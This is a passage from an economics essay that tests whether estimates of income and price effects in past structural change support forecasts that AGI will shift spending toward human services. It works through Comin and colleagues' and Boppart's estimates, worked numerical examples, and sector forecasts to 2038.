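| 10 times | 27% | 20% | 20% |
| 100 times | 27% | 12% | 11% |
| 1,000 times | 27% | 7% | 6% |

Under Stone-Geary preferences, the income effect is nearly over after the first tenfold gain in income, while under nonhomothetic CES it never ends. The long-run forecast therefore depends partly on which preferences the forecaster assumes, and data can support that assumption only over the range of incomes people have actually had.

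Within that range, the formulas in which the effect lasts fit the data better. Economists test this with relative Engel curves. These plot the log of spending on one sector relative to another against the log of total real spending, holding prices constant. The curves flatten as income rises under Stone-Geary preferences, but are straight lines under nonhomothetic CES.

Comin and colleagues plotted the curves for rich countries between 1970 and 2005 and found no sign of flattening. When they split the observations at the median income, they could not reject that both halves had the same slope. But income explains only 27 percent of the remaining variation in spending on food relative to manufactured goods, and 20 percent for services. With that much scatter, the test could miss a slight bend.

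The gap in ε between food and manufactured goods was −0.89 for American households below the median income and −0.99 for those above it, so if anything food was more of a necessity for the richer half. The gap between services and manufactured goods was 0.75 for the poorer half and 0.59 for the richer half. That difference is in the direction we would expect if income effects flattened as people got richer, but it is smaller than its statistical uncertainty.

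India is a harder test because food takes 52 percent of the average household's spending there. The Indian survey has no reliable prices, so Comin and colleagues compared households in the same district, month and income group, assuming they faced the same prices. This method can estimate only the relative sizes of the ε gaps. The ratio of the services gap to the food gap was −0.78 in India and −0.80 in the United States. They also cite Aguiar and Bils's work on American households and Young's on 56 developing countries, in both of which straight-line Engel curves describe household spending well.

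Alder and colleagues' history fits Stone-Geary even less well. Before the Second World War, the price and quantity of food relative to services in the United States mostly moved in opposite directions, as they would with price effects alone. Since about 1950 both have fallen. This suggests that food's income elasticity relative to that of services fell after the war, so the income effect grew stronger while Americans got richer.

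These observations cover a limited range of incomes. American consumer spending per person, measured by the manufactured goods it could buy, rose about 18-fold between 1900 and 2014. In 2000, consumption per person in Comin and colleagues' countries was also about 18 times higher at the 90th percentile than at the 10th. The table's tenfold row is within this range, but its hundredfold row is well outside it. A curve that stayed straight over an 18-fold rise in spending could bend later, as the flexible class allows.

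The curves also describe very broad sectors. In the American household data, services include housing, utilities, health care, restaurant meals and television subscriptions. When Comin and colleagues divided the economy more finely, they found that income elasticities differ substantially within services. An elasticity of 1.20 for services as a whole therefore doesn't show that richer people want more human work, since housing and television take little of it. All four formulas treat the list of goods as fixed, and Trammell objects to the same assumption in the model behind Imas's forecast.

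## What the studies attribute to income and to prices

American spending since the Second World War is consistent with almost any mixture of income and price effects. Boppart shows why, using three steady trends. While the goods share fell by about 1 percent a year, the amount of services that an average person's spending could buy grew by about 1.6 percent a year, and goods became about 1.6 percent a year cheaper relative to services. For his formula to fit these trends, the exponents r (for income) and γ (for relative prices) must satisfy

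1.6 × r + 1.6 × γ = 1.0

or r + γ = 0.625. If r were 0.625 and γ were zero, rising incomes would explain the whole shift away from goods. If r were zero and γ were 0.625, prices would explain all of it. Both pairs reproduce the trends equally well, and another fifty years of similar data wouldn't help if incomes and relative prices kept rising together.

To get further, researchers need people who face the same prices on different incomes, or countries where incomes and prices took different paths.

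### Where incomes and prices come apart

Two households in the same city in the same month face nearly the same prices, even if one spends three times as much as the other. Comparing their budgets gives the income effect with prices held fixed, provided the researcher allows for differences in what they need. Comin and colleagues allowed for the household head's age, the household's size and its number of earners.

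One-off purchases such as cars can distort the comparison, so economists use an instrument, a variable that affects a household's total spending but is unrelated to what it happened to buy that quarter. Boppart used yearly income, and Comin and colleagues used both yearly income and the household's income quintile.

Prices need an instrument too. If people in one region start to like restaurants more, local restaurants can charge more. A researcher who saw high prices alongside high spending might conclude that diners don't mind paying more, when their enthusiasm had raised the price. Comin and colleagues therefore predicted each region's prices from prices in the other regions, which a purely local change in taste wouldn't affect. A nationwide change could still bias the estimates, so in some versions they also allowed tastes to shift from quarter to quarter across the whole country.

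Country panels follow many countries over many years. Comin and colleagues used data on 39 countries from 1947 onward, averaging 42 years per country. Incomes and relative prices changed quite differently in countries such as South Korea and Ghana. A separate constant for each country and sector accounts for lasting differences, such as national diet, so the estimates come from changes within each country.

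The country data have no instrument equivalent to a household's yearly income, so the estimates assume that changes in national tastes were unrelated to changes in income or prices. Comin and colleagues partly checked this assumption by running the estimates separately for the rich countries of the OECD (the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development) and for the other countries. The results were similar, and the researchers argue that a bias would be unlikely to affect two such different groups in the same way.

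They also measured each sector's size by employment instead of the value of its output. Value is price times quantity, so an error in a recorded price would have affected both sides of the equation and created a false link between prices and sector size.

### Estimates from households and from countries

Comin and colleagues' household estimates use 60,925 observations of spending by urban Americans. Across the six versions they ran, σ ranges from 0.20 to 0.33, and the simplest version gives 0.26. The country panel gives a σ of 0.57, or 0.50 after controlling for imports and exports. The table shows the income elasticities for these estimates.

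| Sample | σ | Agriculture | Manufacturing | Services |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American households, 1999–2010 | 0.26 | 0.37 | 0.83 | 1.20 |
| Average of the country panel | 0.50 | 0.56 | 1.03 | 1.14 |
| Tanzania, 2000 | 0.50 | 0.57 | 1.15 | 1.29 |
| Netherlands, 2000 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.95 | 1.04 |

σ is below 1 in every version, but its exact value is much less certain. The 95 percent confidence interval for the country estimate with trade controls runs from 0.26 to 0.71, and the estimates for OECD countries alone are 0.25 and 0.35.

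Services are also clearly a luxury in the household data but barely one in the country panel, where a Dutch consumer who spends 10 percent more buys only 10.4 percent more services. The difference comes from the income parameter, ε. The gap in ε between services and manufacturing is 0.65 for American households but only about 0.2 across countries. The household figures describe what people buy and the country figures describe where people work, so the two need not match exactly, but a threefold difference is a large one for projections of the growth of services.

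### What "over 73 percent" measures

Comin and colleagues used the country estimates to divide structural change into income and price effects. Their equation for the ratio of service to manufacturing workers has a price term, an income term and a constant for each country. They used each country's actual prices and spending to calculate the price and income terms for every year. They then computed each term's variance, which is the average squared distance from the mean. They did the same for the ratio of farm to manufacturing workers.

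| Share of the variance of the two terms combined | Agriculture relative to manufacturing | Services relative to manufacturing |
|---|---|---|
| Price term alone | 2% | 27% |
| Income term alone | 98% | 84% |
| Overlap between them | 0% | −11% |

The overlap is 100 percent minus the sum of the separate shares. It is positive when the two terms tend to rise and fall together, and negative when they tend to offset each other, as they did slightly for services.

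The headline figure for income, over 73 percent, is 100 minus the 27 percent for prices in the services column. Comin and colleagues describe it as income's share when the overlap is assigned to prices. But the overlap is negative, so assigning it to prices would leave income with 84 percent. Income's share is 73 percent only if the overlap is assigned to income. The 73 percent is the lower of the two possible figures for services, and the figure for agriculture is 98 percent.

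Comin and colleagues have changed their estimate of how much structural change income effects explain. An abstract on a co-author's website gives over 80 percent. In their October 2019 abstract, they wrote that income effects account for over 75 percent of "the observed patterns of structural change", but in the introduction they limited the claim to the shifts in employment that their model predicts. In April 2020, they lowered the figure to 73 percent and removed it from the abstract. Their 2021 abstract in *Econometrica* attributes "the bulk" of change within countries to income and gives no percentage. The "over three quarters" that Imas relies on matches the 2019 drafts.

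Comin and colleagues' division between income and prices applies only to predicted employment, and this limit matters. For services, the variance of the model's predictions is 57 percent of the variance of the actual ratios. The price and income terms account for 61 percent of that, and the country constants account for most of the rest. The variation divided between income and prices is therefore only about 35 percent as large as the variation in the actual data. For agriculture, it is about 45 percent as large.

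The services result also depends heavily on the gap in ε between services and manufacturing. The parameter σ has little direct effect on how the total divides between the price term and the income term, because the factor (1 − σ) multiplies both. Comin and colleagues repeated their estimates using different sectors as the base, the sector against which they measure the others, and the gap changed each time.

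| Base sector | Gap in ε between services and manufacturing | Variance share of the price term, services relative to manufacturing |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturing | 0.17 | 27% |
| Services | 0.23 | 16% |
| Agriculture | 0.26 | 10% |
| All three equally | 0.31 | 8% |

By this test, the headline understates the role of income, because the other bases all give prices a smaller share. But the 95 percent confidence interval for the gap of 0.17 runs from 0.07 to 0.60, and the income term's variance grows with the square of the gap. With nothing else changed, prices would contribute about twice as much variance as income if the true gap were 0.07, and almost none of the variance if it were 0.60.

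The result for agriculture is much more secure. The price term's share is 2 or 3 percent whichever base Comin and colleagues use. Even at the weak end of the confidence interval, the price term's variance would be less than an eighth of the income term's. In OECD countries alone, price effects are larger, at 13 percent for agriculture and 36 percent for services. Comin and colleagues suggest that rich countries' statistical agencies may measure prices better. If so, less accurate price data could understate the price effect elsewhere.

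The evidence that income matters more than prices is therefore strongest for the move out of farming, which rich countries have almost completed. It is weaker for the move from manufacturing to services, which is closer to the change that AGI forecasts describe.

### Why Boppart finds an even split

Boppart reached a different answer for the United States. He took his r of 0.22 from household surveys and obtained a γ of 0.405 by subtraction. He ruled out a purely income-based explanation because it would require an income elasticity for goods of 0.375, far below the 0.78 he found among households.

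This method attributes to prices any part of the fall in the goods share that income can't explain, without measuring how people respond to prices. The price effect would therefore include other causes, such as an aging population that needs more health care. As a test of the method, Boppart checks whether the implied σ is plausible. His estimates put σ at about 0.32 in 1946 and 0.50 in 2011, rising toward 0.6. He notes that other researchers have found similar values, including 0.44 in Stockman and Tesar's work on goods that countries do and don't trade.

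Boppart attributes 56 percent of the shift away from goods in 1946 to income and 44 percent to prices. By 2011, income accounts for 47 percent and prices for 53 percent, and in the long run prices would account for 65 percent. The balance changes because goods fell from 60 percent of spending in 1946 to 34 percent in 2011. A drop in the price of goods therefore makes people better off by less than it once did, so more of the shift counts as a pure price effect. In the published abstract, Boppart calls the two effects "of roughly equal importance".

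The split between income and prices stays fairly even across his estimates of r, which range from 0.18 to 0.23 depending on which household characteristics he controls for. Those estimates would put the price share in 1946 at 54 percent for the lowest r and 41 percent for the highest.

The disagreement between Boppart and Comin and colleagues has little to do with how strongly households respond to income. Comin and colleagues' household estimates for food and manufactured goods, weighted by share of spending, give an income elasticity of 0.69 for all goods, not far from Boppart's 0.78.

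Comin and colleagues offer two explanations. One is that Boppart studied only the United States and put food and manufactured goods in the same sector. When they do the same with their own method, price effects account for 26 percent of the variation, compared with close to zero when agriculture is a separate sector. The other is that Boppart used a different formula. Comin and colleagues created artificial data for a set of countries whose consumers had nonhomothetic CES preferences and fitted both formulas to it. With Boppart's formula, prices accounted for four times as much of the variation as they did with nonhomothetic CES. The choice of formula can therefore change the answer a great deal, but this test can't show which formula describes real consumers, because the artificial consumers were given nonhomothetic CES preferences.

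Some of the gap may also come from how each study measures a contribution. Suppose incomes and prices both push spending steadily toward services, and each causes half of the change. The price term then moves half as far as the total. Because variance is based on squared distances, the price term's variance is only a quarter of the total's. A price share of 26 percent by Comin and colleagues' measure could therefore describe the same history as a price share of about half by Boppart's. This explanation holds only if the two forces moved together, as they nearly did in the postwar United States but did not in the country panel, where the overlap for services is negative.

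A direct calculation also supports a large role for prices in the United States. Between 1946 and 2011, the ratio of services spending to goods spending and the price of services relative to goods both rose almost threefold. With σ between 0.50 and 0.57, as in the country panel, the price rule alone would have raised the spending ratio by 57 to 69 percent. On a log scale, which treats equal percentage changes as equal steps, that is between two fifths and a half of the actual rise. With the household σ of 0.26, prices would explain nearly three quarters of it. But the household estimates also imply a strong income effect, and the two effects together would predict a larger shift than actually occurred.

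### What counts as a service

*Two Perspectives on Preferences and Structural Transformation* (Herrendorf, Rogerson and Valentinyi, 2013) found that, in American data from 1947 to 2010, income dominates under one definition of a sector, while prices matter much more under another.

The final-spending definition counts the whole price of a cotton shirt as spending on manufactured goods, because the shopper buys a manufactured good. The value-added definition divides the price among the industries that contributed to the shirt, counting the cotton as agriculture, the spinning and sewing as manufacturing, and the shop's work as services.

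The study estimates σ at 0.85 when sectors are defined by final spending. If relative prices are held at their 1947 level while total spending grows as it did, the calculated shares follow the real ones closely, though services rise slightly too much and food falls slightly too much. If prices change as they did and total spending is held at its 1947 level, the shares move in the wrong direction. Dropping the income effect from the formula raises the typical error in food's share from 0.4 to 4.0 percentage points.

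With sectors defined by value added, σ is 0.002, which is not statistically different from zero. People appear to consume the output of farms, factories and service industries in nearly fixed proportions, however prices change. The quantity of manufacturing relative to services hardly changed in more than sixty years, although the price of services rose a lot. Neither growth in total spending alone nor prices alone now match the shares well. Dropping the income effect still worsens the fit, but it only doubles the typical error for agriculture, from 0.5 to 1.0 points.

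Food shows why the estimates depend on how sectors are defined. Groceries are a necessity, restaurant meals are a luxury, and people can replace one with the other. The final-spending definition counts groceries as agriculture and restaurant meals as services. When a household gets richer and eats out more, its spending shifts from agriculture to services, which appears as an income effect. When a household eats at home because restaurants have become expensive, its spending shifts the other way, which raises the estimated σ. The value-added definition counts the farm produce in both meals as agriculture, so much of this movement disappears.

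Herrendorf and colleagues worked out that the income effect and the response to prices would both disappear from value-added data if every kind of final product used farm, factory and service inputs in the same fixed proportions. A change in what people bought would then leave the mix of inputs unchanged. They found that final products do use inputs in nearly fixed proportions, but the proportions differ between products, so some income effect remains.

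They also define the terms differently from the other studies. Their price effect is everything that happens when prices change and total spending doesn't, so it includes the gain in well-being when something becomes cheaper and the loss when something becomes more expensive. Comin and colleagues and Boppart count those as income effects. In the earlier example of the household with $100, the whole 7.5-point fall in food's share would be a price effect by their definition, including the 2.2 points that came from being better off. This may partly explain why prices alone pushed the final-spending shares in the wrong direction, since more expensive services make people poorer, and poorer people spend a larger share on food.

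How sectors are defined can't explain the whole disagreement with Comin and colleagues. Their country panel sorts workers by the industry that employs them, which is closer to value added than to final spending, yet they still find that income dominates. When they repeated the household estimates with spending assigned to sectors by value added, services remained a luxury and food a necessity, σ was between 0.3 and 0.5, and food's response to income was, if anything, a little weaker.

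Part of the remaining difference comes from the formula Herrendorf and colleagues use, a version of Stone-Geary preferences in which the income effect comes from fixed amounts of food and services. In their value-added estimates, the fixed amount of food was worth 8 percent of total spending in 1947 and 0.4 percent in 2010. The formula therefore makes the estimated income effect shrink over time, regardless of the actual effect.

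The sample matters even more for a formula of this kind, which can give a large income effect or almost none depending on which countries the researcher includes. Herrendorf and colleagues fitted it to the United States alone. In their final-spending estimates, the fixed amount of services was worth 73 percent of total spending in 1947 and 32 percent in 2010. When Comin and colleagues fitted Stone-Geary preferences to all 39 countries at once, the fixed amounts never came to more than 0.1 percent of American spending. The amounts had to be the same for every country and small enough that Tanzanians could still buy food and some services, which made them tiny by American standards.

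Estimates of σ and the fit of the model also depend on how the data treat investment and government consumption. Buera and Kaboski studied American value added from 1870 to 2000 and concluded that a standard model could not explain the growth of services after 1960. Herrendorf and colleagues attribute this conclusion to the assumption that manufacturing produces all investment goods. Services supplied about a third of the value added in investment in 1947 and about half by 2010, so the assumption makes consumers appear to have moved toward services faster than they did. According to Boppart, Herrendorf and colleagues found in an earlier version of their work that σ for final spending was 0.81 with government consumption included and 0.52 without it.

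Both definitions of a sector are valid, but they suit different questions. Final spending describes what people choose to buy, while value added is closer to who gets paid, since the price of a restaurant meal goes to farmers, food processors and landlords as well as cooks and waiters. Herrendorf and colleagues warn against combining preferences estimated from final spending with a model of production based on value added. A forecaster would make a similar mistake by applying the income elasticity of restaurant meals from a household survey directly to restaurant wages.

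### Smaller sectors

A σ near zero between broad sectors is compatible with a σ well above 1 between particular products, such as a concert and a recording of it, because switching between products can leave the split between sectors almost unchanged. Herrendorf and colleagues give the example of someone who chooses between the movies and a sports event. Both use buildings and the work of performers, so switching from one to the other barely changes the split between goods and services, even if the person considers them close substitutes.

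When Comin and colleagues separated housing, including utilities, from other services in the American household data, housing had an ε of about 1.9. This was somewhat higher than for other services, but the difference was within the margin of statistical error. Removing housing left the income response of services relative to manufactured goods about the same. Housing therefore isn't the only reason that services are a luxury, but it may be one of the most income-sensitive parts of the budget.

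Comin and colleagues also divided the economies in their country panel into nine sectors. Agriculture and mining had the lowest income elasticities, and finance, insurance and real estate had the highest. The ranking was very similar in OECD and non-OECD countries. The comparison excludes government services, which were missing for about a third of the observations, so it may omit much public teaching and health care.

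The top sector in this ranking is finance, insurance and real estate, which fits poorly with the view that richer people will pay mainly for human contact. It includes rents on land and buildings, and a good deal of office work that AGI could do. The other sectors are also hard to interpret. One combines wholesale and retail trade with hotels and restaurants, so it includes both warehouse work and waiting tables. Another combines transport with storage and communication. The sectors group purchases by the industry that produces them, and none of them separates purchases in which the buyer wants a person to do the work from purchases in which the buyer only wants the result.

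## What happens when the estimates are extended to nearly free goods

### From past structural change to the relational sector

Imas applies the finding that income effects drove most of past structural change to an economy in which AI makes most goods cheap. Lower prices make people better off, and they then move their spending toward goods with high income elasticities. He expects the relational sector to have especially high ones, because part of what people want from it is to have something that others can't, and that desire is hard to satisfy. Baumol's cost disease adds to the shift. If buyers value a service because a person provides it, automating it destroys some of its value, so it stays expensive while other things get cheap.

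Imas also claims, more boldly, that the relational sector would grow "even if rates of automation were similar across sectors", as long as richer households want more of what it provides. In that case relative prices would not change, and the whole shift would be an income effect.

The technical note accompanying Imas's essay models this by combining nonhomothetic CES preferences, sectors whose productivity grows at different rates, and a desire for what others can't have. In the model, automated sectors shrink as a share of GDP and relational sectors grow. Imas limits the forecast to rich countries, where rising incomes can pay for the transition, and is more worried about countries that depend on producing commodities for rich ones. He also concedes that demand for human services may have a limit, because people have only so much time to enjoy them.

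The forecast is that spending will move toward human work, mainly because incomes will rise. The preferences in the note are the ones Comin and colleagues used, so we can check both the predicted shift and the explanation for it against their results.

### Which sector keeps a lasting share

Comin and colleagues worked out what happens in the very long run if every sector's productivity keeps growing at its own constant rate. Their answer follows from the formula for spending shares. Apart from a constant for tastes, good i's share is

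shareᵢ = (pᵢ × C^εᵢ / E)^(1−σ)

where p is the price, C is well-being (which they call real consumption) and E is total spending. E/pᵢ is the amount of good i that the entire budget could buy. The share of good i stays constant only if C^εᵢ grows exactly as fast as that amount, so each good has its own growth rate of C at which its share would hold steady.

Suppose σ is below 1. If C grew faster than the steady rate for some good, that good's share of spending would rise without limit, which is impossible because the shares add up to 1. So C can grow only as fast as the lowest steady rate among the goods. The good with that rate keeps a lasting share of spending, and the shares of all the others shrink toward zero. When σ is above 1, the exponent 1−σ is negative and the argument reverses, so the good with the highest steady rate keeps the lasting share.

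Comin and colleagues write the yearly growth factor of C for each good as

[(1 + γ₀)^(αᵢ/(1−α₀)) × (1 + γᵢ)]^(1/εᵢ)

Here γᵢ is productivity growth in sector i, γ₀ is productivity growth in the sector that makes machines and buildings, and αᵢ and α₀ are the two sectors' capital shares. The expression in square brackets is the yearly growth in the amount of good i that the budget could buy. It is larger for capital-intensive sectors, which gain more as capital accumulates. Real consumption grows at the smallest of these values if σ is below 1 and at the largest if σ is above 1. Unless two sectors tie exactly, all but one end up with a negligible share of total spending, even though they produce more every year.

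In an example without capital, productivity grows by 10 percent a year in automated goods, with an ε of 1, and by 2 percent a year in human services, with an ε of 1.4. The growth factors are 1.10 for automated goods and 1.02^(1/1.4), or about 1.014, for human services. If σ is below 1, human services end up with nearly all spending, and real consumption grows by only 1.4 percent a year, however fast productivity grows in automated goods. If σ is above 1, automated goods end up with nearly all spending, and real consumption grows by 10 percent a year.

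A high ε lowers a sector's growth factor, which helps it keep its share when σ is below 1. In this example, human services would lose share to the automated goods only if productivity in human services grew by more than 14.3 percent a year, faster than in the automated goods. So Imas's bolder claim holds in the model. With equal productivity growth, the sector with the higher ε gains share.

But if productivity in human services doesn't grow at all, ε stops mattering, because the growth factor for human services is 1 raised to some power, which is always 1. A person's time would keep the lasting share even if richer people were no keener on it than poorer people, or less keen, because everything else becomes plentiful and σ is below 1. So if AGI makes everything cheap except human work, the estimates of σ matter more to the long-run result than the estimates of income effects.

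### When only machine-made goods get cheaper

The long-run condition gives the destination and leaves out the journey. An invented economy shows what a single large fall in prices would do. Households spend half their money on automated goods and half on human services, σ is 0.5, and ε is 1 for automated goods and 1.4 for human services. Money income never changes. If pₐ and pₕ are the prices of the two goods relative to their starting levels, and C starts at 1, the two shares must satisfy

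½ × (pₐ × C)^0.5 + ½ × (pₕ × C^1.4)^0.5 = 1

If automated goods become 100 times cheaper while the price of human services stays the same, the equation becomes 0.05 × C^0.5 + 0.5 × C^0.7 = 1, where the first term is the share of automated goods and the second is the share of human services. C is then about 2.4, which puts the share of human services at 92 percent.

The logarithm of the ratio of the two shares is the sum of a price term and an income term, the same division Comin and colleagues use. The price term is 0.5 × ln 100, or 2.30, and the income term is 0.5 × 0.4 × ln 2.4, or 0.18. Prices therefore explain 93 percent of the shift.

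If both goods become 100 times cheaper, relative prices don't change, so the price term is zero. Real consumption rises about 41-fold, and the entire shift in what people buy comes from the income effect.

| | Only automated goods 100 times cheaper | Both 100 times cheaper |
|---|---|---|
| Human services' share of spending (50% at first) | 92% | 68% |
| Real consumption | 2.4 times | 41 times |
| Budget that would be as good at the old prices | 2.9 times | 100 times |
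| Quantity of human services bought | 1.8 times | 136 times |
| Quantity of automated goods bought | 15 times | 64 times |
| Part of the shift that prices explain | 93% | 0% |

Both columns have the same households with the same tastes. Only the pattern of productivity growth differs, and it raises the contribution of prices from zero to nearly all of the change. The estimate that income caused about three quarters of past structural change reflects the productivity histories of 39 countries as well as their consumers' preferences, so it doesn't carry over to an economy where productivity grows in a new pattern.

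This weakens Imas's explanation more than his forecast. The shift toward human services is larger in the first column, where income contributes almost nothing, than in the second, where it contributes everything. People also gain much less in the first column, because half of what they used to buy hasn't become any cheaper. Even if automated goods were free, real consumption in this economy would rise only 2.7 times, which is as good as having 3.3 times the budget at the old prices. The income term can therefore never exceed 0.2, while the price term has no upper limit, so the price effect makes up more of the shift as the goods get closer to free.

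Income effects of the estimated size also work slowly without price effects. Human services would reach 90 percent of spending if automated goods alone became 58 times cheaper, but if automated goods and human services got cheaper together, both would have to become about 1.5 million times cheaper. This second number is extremely sensitive to the estimates. It is about 850 with Comin and colleagues' household figures for manufactured goods and services (a σ of 0.26 and an ε of 1.65 for services), and roughly 87 billion with the gap in ε of about 0.2 that they find across countries. So the view that income effects alone will make human work most of the economy depends on the household estimates being the right ones.

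The second column is also hard to reconcile with the limits on human services. If people value a nurse's attention, each hour of it takes an hour of a nurse's time, and nobody can supply 136 times as many hours. Some services could become partly cheaper. Imas gave Patel the example of a doctor whose paperwork and phone calls are automated, while a person still delivers the diagnosis and offers support. If the doctor had spent a fifth of the working day with patients, automating everything else would let the same doctor see five times as many. Any further gain would require patients to accept less of the doctor's time. The first column is the better guide to goods whose value depends on a person.

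### The starting share

Starting with an even split of spending favors human services. We don't know how much people now spend on things they want a person to provide, and any estimate depends heavily on what counts. The jobs on Imas's broad list, which includes education, care and hospitality, employ nearly 50 million Americans and make up more than a quarter of all jobs, but many of those workers do tasks that customers would happily leave to a machine. Trammell's narrower category of human performers accounts for close to zero spending. The next table uses the same preferences and makes only automated goods 100 times cheaper.

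| Human services' share at the start | Share afterwards | Real consumption | Part of the shift that prices explain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 92% | 2.4 times | 93% |
| 10% | 66% | 15 times | 81% |
| 1% | 19% | 67 times | 73% |

Households that spend little on human services gain a great deal when everything else gets cheap, so the income effect grows, but it remains smaller than the price effect in every row. The starting share of spending on human services affects the outcome far more than the split between the two effects does. When that share is 1 percent, four fifths of spending still goes to machine-made goods and services even after their prices fall a hundredfold.

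### Far outside the data

Between 1946 and 2011 the price of services relative to goods rose almost threefold in the United States. A hundredfold change is far larger. The assumption that σ stays constant over such a range is made for convenience, and nobody has tested it. The known uncertainty about σ matters less. Across the 95 percent confidence interval of Comin and colleagues' country estimate, from 0.26 to 0.71, the share of human services in the first case (with an even split at the start) falls from 97 to 81 percent. Any σ well below 1 gives a similar result.

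These estimates compare broad sectors, but after AGI the choice that matters may be between a human nurse and an AI nurse at a hundredth of the price. Those are much closer substitutes than nursing and furniture. Nonhomothetic CES in its basic form has a single σ, so it can't treat both comparisons correctly. Comin and colleagues cite later work by Duernecker and others that nests one such system inside another to study shifts within services.

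A nested version of the invented economy shows how much this matters. Suppose half of spending goes to services, as before, but people and AI each supply half of them. AI services and ordinary goods then become 100 times cheaper, while the price of human services stays the same. The σ between services and goods is still 0.5, and the ε's are still 1.4 and 1.

| σ between human and AI versions of a service | All services, share of spending afterwards | Human services, share of spending afterwards |
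|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 88% | 80% |
| 2 | 73% | 0.7% |

Human services start at 25 percent of spending in both rows. In the second row their share falls almost to zero, even though services as a whole grow from 50 to 73 percent. An economist who looked only at the broad sectors would see services gaining share, much as they have for a century, and would notice nothing unusual.

Imas acknowledges this weakness. He told Patel that the argument works only if a person differs from a horse. Horses were a means of transport, and travelers cared about the journey, so cars could replace horses completely. If replacing a person with a machine doesn't lower the value of a service enough, or does so in too few jobs, "then this story doesn't work anymore". He wants to test this with surveys asking what people would pay for a service done entirely by machines, and for the same service with one task left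 to a person. Nobody has collected such data across the economy, and the historical estimates can't substitute for it.

The broad sectors behind those estimates also combine services that need a person with many that don't. *Structural Change at a Disaggregated Level*, an analysis of the postwar American economy, finds that the mix of services within such sectors largely explains why people have bought relatively more services even as services became relatively more expensive. What looks like a general taste for services among richer people may therefore partly be a taste for a few kinds of service, and not necessarily the kinds they want a person to provide.

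### An economy in which every sector needs workers

In Comin and colleagues' model, each sector's output is

output = A × K^α × L^(1−α)

where A is productivity, K is capital, L is labor and α lies strictly between 0 and 1. If L is zero, so is output. However productive the machines become, no sector can run without people, and wages always take the fraction 1−α of the value that a sector produces. A sector in which α is 0.4 pays 60 cents of every dollar to its workers, whether it makes steel or gives violin lessons.

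That was a reasonable description of the past, and it let Comin and colleagues use employment shares in place of spending shares. Under the premise of AGI, it fails for most of the economy. Producing fully automated goods would involve no wages, so a shift in spending between them and human services could change the labor share a lot, but in the model the labor share can only move within the range of the sectors' values of 1−α.

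Trammell told Patel that he expects a qualitative change when some goods need no human work anywhere in the supply chain, but that the effect on capital's overall share is ambiguous. The quantity of automated goods could rise without limit while the value people put on an extra unit falls even faster, in which case capital's share would shrink. In the price rule, this is the case where σ is below 1, as the invented economy assumes.

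The model also has a fixed list of goods. Comin and colleagues can divide the economy into as many sectors as they like, but a sector that doesn't exist yet has no ε and no share, and the survival condition applies only to sectors that existed at the start. This is Trammell's main objection to the technical note, and it could matter more than all the other limits combined.

### Forecasts for the next twenty years

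Professional forecasts of structural change extend the estimates much less far. *The Past and Future of U.S. Structural Change* (Foerster, Hornstein and colleagues, 2025) forecasts how American GDP will divide among five sectors in 2038: construction, durable goods, nondurable goods (mainly food and clothing), intellectual property products (such as software, research and technical services), and all other services, including health care and education.

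Intellectual property products grew from 4.3 percent of GDP in 1947 to 12.7 percent in 2018, while the share of durable goods fell by almost exactly as much. Households contributed little to this shift. Firms in nearly every industry replaced machinery and other durable inputs with software and research, mostly because software and research became more useful to them. A model of what consumers want as they get richer, such as Imas's, leaves out this kind of change, even though firms are also the main buyers of AI systems.

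Foerster and colleagues model consumers with nonhomothetic CES preferences, using the household estimates (a σ of 0.26 and an ε of 1.65 for services) and each sector's actual productivity growth since the war. Productivity grew more slowly in services than in almost any other sector for nearly the whole period. With the income effect switched off, these differences in productivity growth still move consumer spending from nondurable goods to services. Switching the income effect on doubles the movement, so they conclude that income and prices contributed about equally. Comin and colleagues, whose preferences they borrowed, attribute about three quarters to income. The price effect is large in Foerster and colleagues' results because American productivity growth was so slow in services relative to other sectors.

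The estimates may still understate the role of income. The 1.65 is for services relative to manufactured goods, but Foerster and colleagues apply it to services relative to nondurables, which include food. Food has a much lower ε than manufactured goods, so the true gap between services and nondurables is probably wider. In their model, the missing income effect would show up as an unexplained change in tastes, and the model does show tastes drifting toward services from the mid-1970s.

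The forecasts use two methods. The statistical method extends the long-run trends in the shares, after a transformation that keeps each share between 0 and 100 percent. The model-based method extends the trends in the underlying forces, such as each sector's productivity, and uses the model to calculate the shares.

| Sector | Share of GDP, 2018 | Average change per 20 years, 1947–2018 | Statistical forecast, 2018–2038 | Model forecast, 2018–2038 |
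|---|---|---|---|---|
| Durable goods | 6.3% | −2.2 points | −1.5 | −1.4 |
| Intellectual property products | 12.7% | +2.3 | +3.5 | +1.5 |
| Construction | 3.6% | −0.1 | −0.3 | 0.0 |
| Nondurable goods | 9.2% | −4.1 | −2.6 | −1.3 |
| Other services | 68.2% | +4.1 | +0.9 | +1.2 |

Under both methods, the shift to services such as health care and education slows to less than a third of its historical pace. The methods disagree most about intellectual property products, whose forecast growth more than doubles under the statistical method. Much of this comes from the transformation, which slows the decline of shares already close to zero but leaves a share of 13 percent plenty of room to rise. The choice of formula can therefore matter as much as the data, even over twenty years with no great change in technology.

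Foerster and colleagues handle uncertainty more carefully than the long-range forecasts do. They put a 67 percent chance on the model's figure for other services being between 0.1 and 2.2 points. They also estimate from the data how well durable goods and intellectual property products substitute for each other as inputs, and find elasticities from 0.69 to 2.03 across industries. If software and machinery can be poor substitutes in one industry and good ones in another, using a single σ for human and automated work across the whole economy looks optimistic.

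Their intervals are too narrow, as they acknowledge, because they leave out uncertainty about σ, ε and the other parameters. They also assume that the forces behind the forecast move independently, but a general-purpose technology like AI could raise productivity in many sectors and make software more useful to firms at the same time. In their model, wages are a fixed fraction of each sector's value added, so it can't represent full automation.

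Their data end in 2018, before firms were using generative AI. In slides from July 2026, Foerster, Hornstein and colleagues (2026) still gave the same forecasts from the same data. The forecasts are a useful baseline because they show where the American economy would be heading if AI changed none of the trends of the previous seventy years. A rise of one or two points in the share of services by 2038 would fit those trends, but a jump like the ones in the invented economy would clearly depart from them.

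## How newly invented goods change the forecast

The formulas that economists have fitted to past spending all divide it among a fixed list of goods, but households keep changing which goods they buy. Michelacci, Paciello and Pozzi, in *The Extensive Margin of Aggregate Consumption Demand*, attribute about half of the change in American spending on non-durable goods to households adding or dropping products. Many of the added products are new to the household but not newly invented. But AGI could speed up invention as well as production, so that newly invented goods arrive much faster than they do now.

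### Why a new good isn't just a cheaper one

Economists can treat an invention as a price cut. Before anyone invented the smartphone, its price was in effect "infinite" (Trammell 2026, *GDP and prosperity across technology paths*), or at least so high that nobody would have bought one. An ordinary price cut has a price effect and an income effect, so an invention should have both too.

A made-up example shows where this breaks down. Suppose people can at first buy only horses, which cost $1 each, and that h horses give a household this much well-being:

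10 × (1 − e^(−h/10))

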